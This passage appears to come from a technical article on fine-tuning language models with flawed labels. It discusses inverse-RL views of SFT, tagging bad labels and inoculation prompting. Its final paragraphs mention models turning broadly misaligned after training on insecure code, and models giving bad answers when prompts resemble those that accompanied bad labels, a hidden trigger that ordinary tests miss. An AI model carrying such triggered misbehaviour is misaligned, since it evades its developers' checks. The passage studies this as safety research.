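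Their less compute-intensive version has no separate reward model. Its gradient raises the probability of the label and lowers that of a sampled response. With fresh samples and a directly trained model, the second part averages to zero because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one, and only the SFT gradient remains. In practice, the algorithm passes the difference through a logistic function, as DPO does, and reuses samples for many steps, so any improvement over SFT must come from those two choices.

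The improvements were small. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT rose from 59.5% to 61.0% on an average of six benchmarks, while its MMLU score fell by about a point. SPIN, an earlier method that also contrasts labels with the model's own samples, reached the same average. In the test of the explicit reward model, Li and colleagues used an existing reward model both to choose the 10,000 best demonstrations and to evaluate the results. That model had been trained on human preferences, so it added information that the demonstrations alone did not contain.

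Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposes another method but does not test it experimentally. A second network learns to distinguish labels from the model's responses, and the model is trained to make its responses indistinguishable from labels. This makes it possible to minimise the reverse KL divergence without knowing how likely the annotators were to write each response. Sun expects the method to suit open-ended tasks with few demonstrations, and ordinary SFT to suit tasks with definite answers. But the method only rewards responses for resembling labels, so if 70% of the labels gave the misconception, a model that gave it 70% of the time would meet the training objective.

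Other work finds a reward already present in ordinary SFT. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that SFT is equivalent to a special case of an inverse reinforcement-learning method, and scores each token using the trained model's log-probabilities relative to a baseline. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* derives a similar equivalence and notes that SFT's objective does not limit how far training moves the model. Its simplest remedy is a lower learning rate, which raised win rates on instruction following by up to six percentage points.

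All these methods treat the labels as evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Occasional slips do little harm because they look like noise around a sensible choice, but the methods can't distinguish a mistake that most annotators share from a preference. For example, a developer can't tell from the answers to Question 2 whether people wanted to give the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause or didn't know better, and needs another source for that information.

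### Marking the flaw in the prompt

A developer who knows that some labels are flawed can keep them and mark them as flawed in the prompt. If every entry carries a tag such as "good" or "bad", the model learns a separate label distribution for each tag, and the developer uses the "good" tag after training. On Question 1, with "Sydney" tagged as bad, a perfect copy under the good tag would give the two correct answers in proportions of two to one, the same as after filtering. But the model has also trained on the bad labels, which may have useful grammar, subject matter or partly correct reasoning. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues tried this during pretraining, using automatic scores to assign the tags, and reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten.

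Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, uses an instruction in place of a tag. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removes it before the model is used. Tan and colleagues tested this on labels that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained a model with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and then asked it questions without the instruction. The model answered in capitals but mostly in English, so it had largely not adopted the trait requested in the training prompts.

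The loss may explain why. Suppose that without the instruction the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.1%. The gradient on that word's score then has a magnitude of 0.999, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to speak Spanish everywhere. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the magnitude is only 0.01, leaving little to learn. The same reasoning fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code didn't make models broadly misaligned when the prompts requested it for educational purposes.

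Whoever writes the instruction supplies the information about quality. They have to know what is wrong with the labels but don't have to find every bad one. The method therefore suits a flaw that runs through a whole dataset, such as flattery or code that passes only the visible tests. It helps less with scattered factual errors that nobody has noticed.

The model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour when asked to, and perhaps when a prompt only resembles such a request. Dubiński and colleagues' models gave bad answers mainly when a prompt resembled those that had accompanied bad labels, which shows how ordinary tests can miss a link between prompt and behaviour. A developer who inoculates a model against flattery should therefore test it with prompts that resemble the inoculating instruction, including ones that merely ask the model to be kind.
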